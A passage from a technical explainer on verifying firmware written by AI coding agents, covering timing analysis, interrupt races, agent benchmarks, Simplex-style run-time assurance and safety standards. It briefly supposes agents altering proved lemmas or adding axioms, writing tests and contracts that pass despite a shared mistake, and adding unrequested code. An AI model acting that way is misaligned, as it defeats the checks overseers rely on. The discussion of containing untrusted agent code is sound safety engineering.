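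Assuming the worst at every step isn't always safe either. On Motorola's ColdFire 5307 processor, a slow fetch could make the program finish sooner. The processor predicts which way a branch will go and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong prediction wastes time and pushes useful instructions out of the cache. A slow fetch at the right moment prevents the prediction, which saves more time than the fetch takes. For such processors, the tool has to follow both possibilities wherever it can't rule one out. Wilhelm and colleagues report analysis times of a few minutes for simple processors and about a day for a complex one running complex software.

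Processors with several cores add another source of delay, because the cores often share memory. Suppose four cores take turns and each access lasts 10 cycles. A core may have to wait for the other three, so a safe bound is 40 cycles per access, even if the others are usually idle. All the tools in the 2008 survey were limited to single processors. Giving each core its own memory avoids much of the problem. A manufacturer that wants to prove its heater meets a deadline can also choose a chip with one core and no cache.

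### From execution time to response time

Suppose two other pieces of code can interrupt the heater monitor. An interrupt handler runs every 5 ms and takes 1 ms, and the thermostat's control task runs every 10 ms and takes 2 ms. The monitor takes 3 ms and must finish within 10 ms, before its next call is due. Its response time R is the smallest solution of

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ.

Here C is the monitor's own execution time, and the sum covers every higher-priority task j, which takes Cⱼ and runs every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up, since a handler that runs every 5 ms can start twice within 6 ms. R appears on both sides, so an engineer starts with R = 3 and puts each result back into the formula until it stops changing:

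3 + ⌈3/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈3/10⌉ × 2 = 6

3 + ⌈6/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈6/10⌉ × 2 = 7

3 + ⌈7/5⌉ × 1 + ⌈7/10⌉ × 2 = 7

The monitor always finishes within 7 ms and meets its deadline. This bound also determines how far below 50 N must be. With N = 49, the monitor calls `heater_off()` within 490 + 7 = 497 ms, which leaves 3 ms for the relay to open.

Now suppose an agent rewrites the interrupt handler so that it produces the same results but takes 3 ms. The formula gives

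3 + ⌈3/5⌉ × 3 + ⌈3/10⌉ × 2 = 8

3 + ⌈8/5⌉ × 3 + ⌈8/10⌉ × 2 = 11,

which already exceeds the deadline. In every 10 ms, the handler needs 6 ms, the control task 2 ms and the monitor 3 ms, or 11 ms in total. The monitor gets only the 2 ms that the others leave, so it completes a call every 15 ms on average if the scheduler queues late calls. Fifty high readings then take about 750 ms instead of 500. If the scheduler instead skips a call while the previous one is still running, and all three tasks start together, the monitor completes one call every 20 ms and the shutdown takes about a second.

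The agent did not change the monitor's code, and each call still computes the same result from the same reading, so every proof about the outputs remains valid. According to the formula, the handler could have taken up to 2.5 ms. A manufacturer could give the agent that figure as a limit and run the timing tool after every revision.

The formula applies to a single processor on which higher-priority code always runs first. It assumes that no task starts more often than its period allows, which is hard to ensure for an external interrupt. A loose wire that triggers the handler every millisecond would invalidate the guarantee. The execution times also have to include the time spent switching between tasks. This can be long on a chip with a cache, because a handler may push the monitor's instructions out of the cache.

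### Machine-checked scheduling proofs

Researchers have published response-time formulas for many kinds of scheduler, but some of the handwritten proofs behind them turned out to be wrong. Prosa, a library of definitions and proofs for the Rocq proof assistant, aims to prevent such errors. In January 2026, the Prosa project released pyRTA, a Python library that implements Prosa's verified analyses. A related tool, POET, produces response-time bounds with certificates that Rocq can check.

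Agents have begun to extend the library. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ProsaBuddy*, took 24 lemmas about scheduling on several processors from research papers and a textbook, and translated them into Rocq by hand. Their agent, based on GPT-5.4, proved 17 of them with a limit of 50 million tokens per lemma. Using up that limit took three to five hours in most cases. None of the other systems they tried proved more than three. An audit compared each file with the original to check that the agent had not altered the lemma or added an axiom. The agents received the published proofs as hints, and the lemmas built on definitions already in Prosa, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could develop a new analysis alone.

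A correct theorem about timing may not hold for the real system if its model of the scheduler is wrong. Bedarkar and colleagues describe two published analyses of ROS 2, widely used software for robots, that gave a maximum response time for tasks that might never run. The analyses were correct for their model, but the model misrepresented how ROS 2 collects waiting tasks.

RefinedProsa closes this gap for a small C scheduler called Rössl, which resembles the default one in ROS 2. Rössl checks for new jobs, picks the one with the highest priority, runs it to the end and starts again. The researchers first proved that the C code always performs these actions in the right order. They then derived a response-time bound for every job from an assumed worst-case execution time for each action and an assumed maximum rate at which jobs arrive. The bound is guaranteed only if those assumptions hold,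 and they have to come from measurement or a timing tool.

Schedulers like Rössl never interrupt a job, which makes them simple enough for very small chips. But an urgent job may have to wait for a less urgent one to finish. If an 8 ms display update starts just before the heater monitor is due to run, the monitor can't finish in less than 11 ms.

*Deductive Verification of Cooperative RTOS Applications* (2025) covers similar programs for FreeRTOS, an operating system for microcontrollers. In these programs, each task runs until it gives up the processor. The method translates the program for the VerCors verifier and proves timing-related properties as well as properties of the outputs. Its examples include an adaptive cruise control. *Deductive Verification for Earliest Deadline First Scheduler Implementations* (2026) covers schedulers that always run the task with the nearest deadline.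 It cites a 2024 report of possible faults in the scheduler of this type included with Zephyr, another operating system for small devices.

### Interrupts between two instructions

The earlier proof about `monitor_step` assumed that no other code changes its data while it runs. An interrupt handler can break this assumption because it can run between almost any two machine instructions.

Suppose the handler measures the temperature in tenths of a degree and stores it for the monitor. An 8-bit processor needs two bytes for such a number and reads them one at a time. It stores 76.8 °C as a high byte of 3 and a low byte of 0 (3 × 256 + 0 = 768), and 76.7 °C as a high byte of 2 and a low byte of 255 (2 × 256 + 255 = 767). The monitor reads the low byte of 76.8 °C, which is 0. Then the handler runs and stores 76.7 °C. The monitor then reads the new high byte, 2, and gets 2 × 256 + 0 = 512, or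 51.2 °C.

If the limit is 70 °C, both real temperatures were too high, but the monitor counts a normal reading. Its counter goes down by one instead of up, which can delay the shutdown by two calls, or 20 ms. This is a race, a fault whose effect depends on the order in which two pieces of code run.

Testing is unlikely to reveal it. If the two reads are two cycles apart, the gap lasts 0.125 µs at 16 MHz. A handler that runs every 5 ms on an independent clock has a one in 40,000 chance of hitting the gap on each reading. That comes to about one hit every seven minutes, and a hit only matters if the temperature crosses a multiple of 25.6 °C at that moment.

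The usual fix is to disable interrupts while the monitor copies the two bytes, which delays the handler by a few cycles. An agent that disabled them for the whole of `monitor_step` would also remove the race, but the handler might then have to wait 3 ms. A response-time calculation for the handler has to include this delay.

A bounded model checker such as CBMC can find the race if the engineer lets the handler run between the two reads:

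```c
uint8_t low = temp_low;
if (nondet_bool()) sensor_interrupt();   /* may run here */
uint8_t high = temp_high;
```

`nondet_bool()` returns an arbitrary true or false value, so CBMC checks both cases. A clean result covers only the places where the engineer inserted the handler and the number of interrupts the code allows. The engineer also has to write the code so that it accesses the two-byte reading one byte at a time, as the compiled code does on this chip. Ordinary C code treats that access as a single step, so checking that version would miss the fault.

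Static analysers such as Astrée, a commercial tool based on abstract interpretation, assume that an interrupt can occur anywhere the program permits one. They can show that races are absent if the engineer lists all the handlers and their priorities correctly, but they may also warn about accesses that can never conflict. *Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (2025) describes how the huge number of possible interrupt timings slows such tools. It also warns that language models trained on general code may lack the knowledge of interrupts and timing needed to find these faults on their own.

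The tool SDRacer uses static analysis to find possible races, then runs the program on a virtual device and forces interrupts at the suspicious points. It also suggests repairs. *Automatic Detection, Validation and Repair of Race Conditions in Interrupt-Driven Embedded Software* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of SDRacer on nine real C programs. A reproduced race gives an agent a concrete failure to fix, but the code may still contain races that SDRacer didn't reproduce.

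### Registers that change by themselves

Firmware controls hardware through device registers, which look like memory addresses in C. Their contents can change even if no code writes to them. In this example, the register `ADC_VALUE` always holds the latest measurement:

```c
if (ADC_VALUE > TEMP_LIMIT)
    last_high = ADC_VALUE;      /* reads the register again */
```

The temperature may fall between the two reads of `ADC_VALUE`, so `last_high` may not exceed the limit. If `ADC_VALUE` were ordinary memory, `last_high` would always exceed it. Marking the register `volatile` requires the compiler to perform both reads, and a sound tool must then allow for a different value each time.

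The safest model lets every read return any value that fits in the register. A proof under this model holds however the sensor behaves, even if it breaks. But it can't show that a wait loop without a limit will end, or anything else that depends on the hardware working. To prove that the reading is recent or that the relay opens, an engineer has to write a more detailed model of the device, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

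Reading or writing a register can also change the device. On many chips, firmware clears a warning flag by writing a 1 to it. The C statement `STATUS |= 1` then clears every flag that was set, not just the first, because it reads all the flags, sets the first and writes everything back. If one of those flags recorded a fault in the heater's relay, the firmware would lose that warning. A tool that treats `STATUS` as ordinary memory can't detect this.

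### Where hardware models go wrong

Engineers build hardware models mainly from datasheets, which are often incomplete. For EmbedGym, Zhao and colleagues had agents write simulated components from datasheets and existing driver code. In a trial with 16 components, the agents wrote 1,085 requirements for registers, commands and timing, and a person had to settle 61 open questions about them. When the agents moved the simulated components to other processors, they found missing features and bugs in the processor emulators.

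Timing models are harder to check because manufacturers rarely disclose enough about how their processors work internally. Engineers can compare a model's predictions with measurements, but this is a form of testing, so it can reveal errors but can't prove the model correct.

A model can also omit something important by design. EmbedGym starts its test clock when the application begins so that it can use the same tests on every board, which means the tests don't count startup time. An 8-bit AVR processor starts the application 4 µs after power-on, but the ESP32-S3, a popular chip for connected devices, takes 402 to 502 ms. If a heater controller built on the ESP32-S3 restarted while the heater was too hot, startup could use up most or all of the controller's half second before the monitor's first call.

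### How agents do on simulated hardware

EmbedGym's 598 tasks, published in November 2026, involve sensors, motors, displays and wireless links, with 41 components and four microcontrollers in all. The agents can't see the final tests. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, attempted every task with three levels of feedback:

| What the agent could use | Tasks passed | Fixed since the row above | Broken since the row above |
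|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 79.9% | | |
| Also the running program's text output | 80.8% | 7.1% | 6.1% |
| Also control of the inputs and a view of the hardware's state | 89.1% | 11.3% | 2.9% |

Text output alone hardly helped. With unchanging inputs, faulty code often looked right and correct code sometimes looked wrong, so agents broke almost as many programs as they fixed. On tasks with analog inputs, such as knobs and simple sensors, agents with text output passed 29% of the cases they had failed with compiler messages alone. Controlling the inputs raised this to 83%. On network tasks, it raised the pass rate only from 21% to 27%, probably because network programs already print useful messages as they run.

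Zhao and colleagues looked at 309 tasks that agents solved only with full access. In 33.0% of them, the original fault was reversed logic, such as an alarm that sounded below its threshold instead of above it. In another 27.2%, the fault was in code that controls a component, such as a wrong register address or conversion formula. A proof would catch these device-specific mistakes only if its hardware model or contract included the right address, polarity or formula.

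Extra attempts did not make up for poorer feedback. In the 30 steps after the first successful build, the pass rate rose by 18.2 percentage points with full access but only 4.5 with compiler messages. In 96.8% of the failures that remained with full access, the agent had changed the inputs and watched the result, so a lack of testing was rarely the cause.

The closed-loop benchmark that García-Carrasco and colleagues published in October 2026 has only five tasks, but its firmware controls simulated physical processes. These include the heated chamber described earlier, a pressure vessel that must stay vented while its door is open, and a filter tank that must go through several stages in order. Seven models attempted each task three times with each of four kinds of feedback, for 420 runs in all. The table shows how many of 15 runs passed for the four strongest models.

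| Model | One attempt, no testing tools | Agent's own tests only | Also told whether each submission passed | Also told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

With 15 runs per entry, only differences of roughly 45 percentage points or more would be statistically reliable. Still, the weakest model in the table improved a great deal once it was told what had failed, which suggests that it was better at repairing code than at testing it. When models had only their own tests to go by, only GPT-5.4 solved the hardest task, the filter tank, and it did so in two of three runs. Newer models would probably do better.

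Several faults in this benchmark concern time. In the simplest task, a tank-filling controller must switch the pump off if it receives no valid reading for one second. An agent's own tests can also miss this timeout. A heater monitor needs a similar rule because, if its sensor stops sending data, the last normal reading could stay in place indefinitely.

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about races or worst-case timing. García-Carrasco and colleagues say their tasks leave out interrupt-heavy firmware, and their simulated processes advance in fixed steps. EmbedGym can check the timing of events to within 0.1 ms, but each test follows only one schedule of inputs. An agent could pass every task in both benchmarks and still write a handler that makes the heater monitor run late.

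### What tests on the real device add

Simulation lets engineers repeat a run exactly, make a sensor fail without damaging hardware and force an interrupt at a chosen instruction. It can't show that the real chip behaves like the simulated one. Emulators that execute the right instructions may still get their timing wrong. Wilhelm and colleagues cite a comparison with a real processor in which several simulators had large errors.

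To time the real monitor, an engineer can have the firmware switch a spare pin on at the start of `monitor_step` and off at the end, and measure the pulse with an oscilloscope. If the monitor ever takes 3.2 ms without being interrupted, the computed bound of 3 ms is wrong, and so is either the hardware model or one of the annotations. A longest measurement of 2.8 ms is consistent with the bound but doesn't prove it. García-Carrasco and colleagues expect real hardware to reveal problems that their simulation can't, such as sensor jitter, communication delays and faults during start-up.

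A fault can also appear in simulation but not on a real board, as happened with a cloned compass chip in the EmbedGym trial. The agent's program read only two of the sensor's three axes. The original chip holds its old values until the firmware has read all three, so in the simulation the heading froze at its first value. The clone has no such lock, so the fault did not appear on the board. A manufacturer that had tested only with the clone and later bought the original chips would have shipped compasses with frozen headings.

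## Can a small trusted part contain code that has not been proved?

The heater's thermostat may be much harder to verify than its monitor. An agent might write hundreds of lines that predict how fast a room cools and revise them every week, and each revision would need new proofs and a new timing analysis. Engineers can instead leave the thermostat unproved and limit the harm it can do. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a small verified part monitors the heater and overrides the thermostat before anything dangerous happens.

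### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes the best-known form of run-time assurance. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove a fast one. They run the fast program first, allow it only to rearrange the list, and check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program does.

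Control commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead checks whether the device can still recover safely from the state the command leads to. A complex, untrusted controller normally runs the device, and a simple, verified controller serves as a fallback. A verified monitor switches to the fallback before the device leaves the states from which the fallback can recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do everything the complex controller does. For the heater, it only has to switch the power off.

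Simplex was originally meant to let factories update their software without fear. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant manager who refused an improved process because the last code change had stopped production. To demonstrate Simplex, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran. They report that the audience's changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

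The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex, but a second controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second controller can handle.

### What has to be proved

A device can be undamaged but already unable to avoid damage. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which no brakes could stop in time.

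Let Rec be the set of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the device safe from then on. Let D be the longest time the monitor and the switch can take to react. Let Reach(x, D) be every state the device could enter within time D of state x, whatever the untrusted controller commands. The monitor may let the untrusted controller carry on in state x only if

Reach(x, D) ⊆ Rec.

If this is true of every state the monitor lets pass, the fallback always takes over in time. The proof covers every possible command, so it stays valid however often an agent rewrites the controller. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common way to meet the condition is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step.

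For the heater, suppose damage starts at 90 °C. After the power goes off, heat stored in the element can raise the temperature by another 3 °C, so the heater is recoverable up to 87 °C. At full power it warms by at most 2 °C per second.

The delay depends on N, the number of high readings the monitor waits for. If the designers choose N = 20, the last of those readings comes within 200 ms. The monitor then needs up to 7 ms to finish, from the earlier response-time calculation, and the relay up to 3 ms to open. The total is 210 ms, or 0.21 s, during which the temperature can rise by 2 × 0.21 = 0.42 °C. The sensor may also read 1 °C too low. The trip point, the reading above which the monitor starts counting, can therefore be at most

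90 − 3 − 0.42 − 1 = 85.58 °C.

If the sensor reports tenths of a degree, the engineer has to round this down to 85.5 °C, because a trip point of 85.6 °C would allow the heater to reach 90.02 °C.

This calculation does not depend on the thermostat's code, because the figure of 2 °C per second already assumes that the element is on all the time, which is the most heat the thermostat can produce. Raising N to 49 to ignore longer bursts of noise would make the delay half a second and the trip point 85 °C, reducing the heater's working range by 0.58 °C.

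The physical figures are part of the trusted base. If a blanket over the heater makes it warm at 4 °C per second, the temperature could reach 85.58 + 1 + 0.84 + 3 = 90.42 °C, or more if the blanket also traps the stored heat. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second monitor that estimates uncertainty in the system and can also trigger the switch. The figures apply only to this heater, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

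The fallback must also be able to override the thermostat. If both control the same relay, the thermostat could close it again just after the monitor opens it. The monitor should have its own relay in series with the thermostat's, so that either can cut the power. After a trip, the monitor should also keep its relay open until someone resets it, which Hobbs and colleagues call latching. Otherwise the thermostat could make the heater cycle around the trip point until the relay's contacts wear out or weld together.

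### Keeping the untrusted code away from the monitor

Sha sets three conditions for the trusted part. It must stay uncorrupted by faults in the unverified code, always run on time, and work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

A memory protection unit is a circuit that checks the processor's memory accesses against a short list of permitted regions. If the thermostat tries to write to the monitor's `count`, for example through a stray pointer, the unit blocks the write and raises an error. This protects the monitor's data as long as only trusted code can edit the list. On many chips the unit does not check direct memory access, in which separate hardware copies data without the processor, so the thermostat must not control that hardware either.

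A time partition reserves a fixed slice of processor time for one part of the software. If the monitor has 3 ms of every 10 ms and nothing can interrupt it during that time, a slow interrupt handler can no longer delay the shutdown. As alternatives, Sha and colleagues describe counting the processor cycles the untrusted code uses or giving the trusted part a higher priority. If the monitor had the highest priority, it would finish within 3 ms instead of 7, whatever the other tasks did. None of these methods helps if the monitor's own execution time exceeds its computed bound.

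A separation kernel lets programs communicate only through channels the designers have set up. If its proof holds, a fault in the thermostat can affect the monitor's memory only through one of those channels. The verified microkernel seL4 can serve as a separation kernel, but it needs a more capable processor than many small microcontrollers have.

A watchdog timer resets the chip unless the software restarts the timer before it runs out. The timer guarantees that a program that stops restarting it won't stay stuck, but not that a running program gives the right answers. Only the monitor should be able to restart the timer, and only after completing a check. Otherwise, the thermostat could keep restarting it while the monitor hangs. The monitor's relay should also need a signal from the chip to stay closed, so that a reset cuts the power.

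A watchdog set to 50 ms could add 50 ms to the heater's delay, which would lower the trip point by 0.1 °C to 85.48 °C. After each reset, the monitor would also have to keep the relay open until it had received several normal readings in a row. Otherwise, a thermostat that repeatedly crashed the chip could run the heater a little longer with each restart.

All of these mechanisms can fail if the chip or the operating system does. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault crashes the fallback or the monitor. Sha therefore suggests putting the trusted part on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure, where operating-system faults can't affect it. *S3A* (2012) builds on such a design to defend against malicious software. Its monitor also checks how long the untrusted controller's tasks take,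 since unusual timing can reveal an intrusion before the physical device behaves oddly.

A heater can also have a simpler safeguard, a thermal fuse that melts at a set temperature and breaks the circuit. It contains no software and still works if the chip is dead or the relay has welded shut. But it reacts more slowly than the monitor, responds only to the temperature where it sits, and has to be replaced after it melts.

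Every added part costs money and can itself fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance if a simple controller would meet the requirements. A heater that only has to hold one temperature may not need a complex thermostat.

### Results from aircraft, spacecraft and robots

The best-documented example is the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), where the untrusted controller is the pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

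Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. When that path comes too close to the terrain in a stored map, the system performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

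Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the F-16 monitor with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organizations helped develop the monitor. The laboratory says it can prevent 98% of F-16 ground collisions of this kind, but a count of saves doesn't show how often it failed to act. The Air Force Reserve Command describes testers working on fixes for problems found after the monitor entered service.

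Recent tests in space provide less evidence about run-time assurance. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), a neural network steered a small satellite in orbit. It had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and keep it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network kept to the Sun limit throughout but stopped meeting the pointing requirement after about 1,250 seconds, when the Sun came too close to the target. A statistical monitor applied to the flight data showed expected performance starting to fall at about 900 seconds. The test shows what the network had learned but not how well an overriding safety system would have protected the satellite, because the paper leaves that system's results to later work.

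Tests of controllers written by AI have so far involved robots. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites the code that controls a simulated robot arm. Fixed limits cap each movement, and if the code fails during a step, the arm receives a command of zero. If a new version doesn't compile or start, the system goes back to the previous one. These precautions are useful, but they don't satisfy the Simplex proof obligation, because a series of small permitted movements can still make the arm hit something, and the previous version is also unproved.

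*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes something closer to a safety monitor. Its coding agent has tools that check for obstacles throughout a task, including when the robot has to touch things. According to the paper, earlier work on such agents measured whether the robot finished its task but not what it hit on the way.

### Devices that can't simply switch off

The heater is an easy case because switching it off is normally safe. That would not be true if it warmed an incubator for newborns. Stopping an infusion pump that delivers a painkiller may be acceptable, but stopping one that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure could kill the patient. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight because it has to keep flying.

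In these cases the fallback must be a working controller, and the engineer has to prove which states it can recover from. Such proofs often cover only part of the true recoverable region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching rule can be only as good as the description of this region. If the description is too cautious, the monitor will take control from the complex controller unnecessarily. Auto GCAS calculates one recovery path at a time, so it does not need a description of the whole region in advance.

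*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea so that even the fallback can be unproved. While the device runs, the fallback proposes a complete plan that should bring it to a safe condition, and a trusted checker tests the plan. If the fallback later fails to produce a good plan, the device follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably avoided collisions. An agent could therefore write both controllers, and the trusted base would contain the checker and its model of the aircraft instead of the fallback.

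### False trips

With a trip point of 85.5 °C and a sensor error of 1 °C, the monitor may shut off a heater whose true temperature is 84.5 °C. If the thermostat often overshoots to that temperature, the frequent shutdowns might eventually lead the owner to bypass the monitor. Because of this risk, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

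In a 1995 study to decide how late Auto GCAS could act, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

A monitor can also intervene gradually. If the heater's power is adjustable, a filter could limit the warming rate to 0.5 × m °C per second, where m is the number of degrees below 86.58 °C, the highest true temperature that leaves enough time to react. At m = 4 the limit would be 2 °C per second, and the thermostat could still use full power. At m = 2 the limit would be 1 °C per second. The temperature could then approach 86.58 °C but never pass it. If the thermostat set the power too high, the filter would reduce it without a sudden shutdown. Hobbs and colleagues describe such filters for aircraft and robots. The filter needs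 a model of how power affects the warming rate, which makes the trusted base larger.

A more accurate monitor would cause fewer false trips, but accurate perception often requires machine learning. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. It derives conditions under which a monitor can use the outputs of untrusted machine-learning components without losing its guarantee.

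### Shared sensors and other common causes

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the main system and its protection. Suppose the thermostat and the monitor share a temperature sensor, and the sensor falls off the heater. It now measures the room air, say 20 °C, so the thermostat sets the heater to full power and the monitor detects no fault.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that each of two parts fails in a year, and β the share of those failures with a common cause. The probability that both fail is about

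βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If p is one in 1,000 and every failure is independent (β = 0), the probability that both parts fail is one in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, it rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Making the monitor's code more reliable would hardly reduce that probability, but adding a second, separately attached sensor could.

Two sensors can still share a data bus. A fault in an AI-written display driver could block the bus and leave the monitor without new readings. The sensors may also share a power supply, and the monitor and the watchdog may share a clock. If that clock runs at half speed, the monitor reacts half as fast and the watchdog does not detect the slowdown.

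The monitor can detect some of these faults by checking that readings are recent and plausible, but the right response depends on the device. If the heater's readings stop, the monitor should cut the power. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not act if a system it depends on has failed, because bad data could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it can't protect a pilot from a hill missing from the database.

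### Harm the monitor can't see

The trip-point calculation bounds only the temperature at the sensor. Another part of the heater could be hotter, or dust on the element could start to smoke at 80 °C. A thermostat that never switches the heater on would always satisfy the monitor, even if the pipes in the house froze.

Sha discusses an infusion pump that gives a patient more painkiller at the push of a button. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, yet the whole system has to be safe. A monitor could enforce a maximum dose per hour, which limits the harm that either the patient or an AI-written controller can cause. But if a nurse loads the wrong drug, or the patient is unusually sensitive to the right one, the permitted dose could still be dangerous. Protecting against that would take another measurement, such as the patient's breathing.

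### A monitor with the same mistake

If an agent writes both the thermostat and the monitor, it may misread the requirement in the same way twice. Suppose it confuses milliseconds with ticks again and sets N to 500. The delay becomes 5.01 seconds, and the temperature can rise by 10.02 °C in that time. With the trip point still at 85.58 °C, the heater could reach 99.6 °C. If the agent also wrote the monitor's contract with the same mistake, the proof would still succeed.

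A second agent might misread the requirement too. Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 article, titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarize Sha's view that reliability depends less on diversity than on a simple and reliable core. The monitor is short enough for a person to write, or at least to read in full, and the trip-point calculation has only five inputs. Someone other than the agent can take the 90 °C limit from the safety requirement and measure the other four on a real heater.

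## What do safety standards require of AI-written code?

Ordinary code falls under the same safety standards whether a person or an AI coding agent wrote it. Most official documents about AI and safety concern products that contain AI, such as a thermostat with a neural network that predicts how fast a room cools. Engineers need new ways to show that such a network is safe because its behaviour comes from training data. A thermostat that runs only ordinary C written by an agent contains no AI. The editions of the standards described here predate coding agents. IEC 61508 dates from 2010, DO-178C from 2011, ISO 26262 from 2018, and IEC 62304 from 2006, with a 2015 amendment.

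All four standards demand more work as the possible harm gets worse.

| Standard | Used for | Levels, from least to most demanding | Structural coverage at the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A | MC/DC required |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | MC/DC highly recommended |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to 4 | MC/DC highly recommended |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to C | No figure set |

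Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and MC/DC is its strictest common form.

### Requirements, reviews and tests

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) template for equipment standards requires manufacturers to develop any software according to DO-178C, at the appropriate level. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, and 30 of them require independence. For Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, it sets 26 objectives, two of which require independence.

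Suppose the heater goes into an aircraft. Its high-level requirement is to cut the power within 500 ms. Engineers break this down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as "call `heater_off()` after 49 high readings in a row". They must be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and back again. Reviewers then compare the code with its low-level requirements, check its stack use and worst-case execution time, and look for overflows and conflicts with interrupts.

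An agent can produce all these links in minutes, but they may not mean much. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists writing requirements for existing code as one use of AI. If an agent did this for a heater monitor with N = 500, it might write a requirement for 500 high readings, and the heater would still run for five seconds even though every link was in order.

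Under DO-178C, verification is independent when a person other than the developer does it, or when a tool does an equivalent check. Because the definition refers to persons, an AI agent reviewing another agent's code would probably count as a tool. The manufacturer would then have to show that the tool is reliable enough to replace a human reviewer.

Structural coverage is easiest to see in one line of C:

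```c
if (count >= N || sensor_failed) heater_off();
```

Level C requires tests that run every statement, and a single test with a high count does that. Level B also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the engineer adds a test with normal readings. Neither test includes a failed sensor. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: one with neither condition true, one with only a high count, and one with only a failed sensor.

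DO-178C measures coverage with tests based on the requirements, partly to find code that no requirement calls for. If an agent adds a logging function that none of these tests run, someone has to find out why it is there. If the agent writes its tests from the code instead, they can reach full coverage without exposing such additions.

Tests can achieve full MC/DC and still miss serious faults. Tests of the uncapped 8-bit counter, for example, can achieve it and end long before the 256th high reading, when the counter overflows. DO-178C separately calls for tests of overflow protection in functions that depend on time, such as filters and delays, so a careful tester should still find the fault.

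ISO 26262 sets a car's safety requirements by how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily people can avoid harm. The worst rating on all three gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. A car heater that could overheat and kill someone would be rated ASIL B if drivers use it often but could nearly always switch it off in time.

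IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 derives, links its safety integrity levels (SILs) to failure rates. At SIL 4, a system in continuous use may have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Because testing can't demonstrate such rates for software, the standard lists methods to use at each level and highly recommends formal proof at SIL 4.

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to plan the work, write requirements, verify the software, manage risks and control changes. Software is in Class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers may count protection outside the software when they assign the class, so a thermal fuse could put an incubator heater's code in a lower class.

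### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for a manufacturer to depend on its results. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists DO-330, a companion to DO-178C that covers tool qualification, and DO-333, which covers formal methods.

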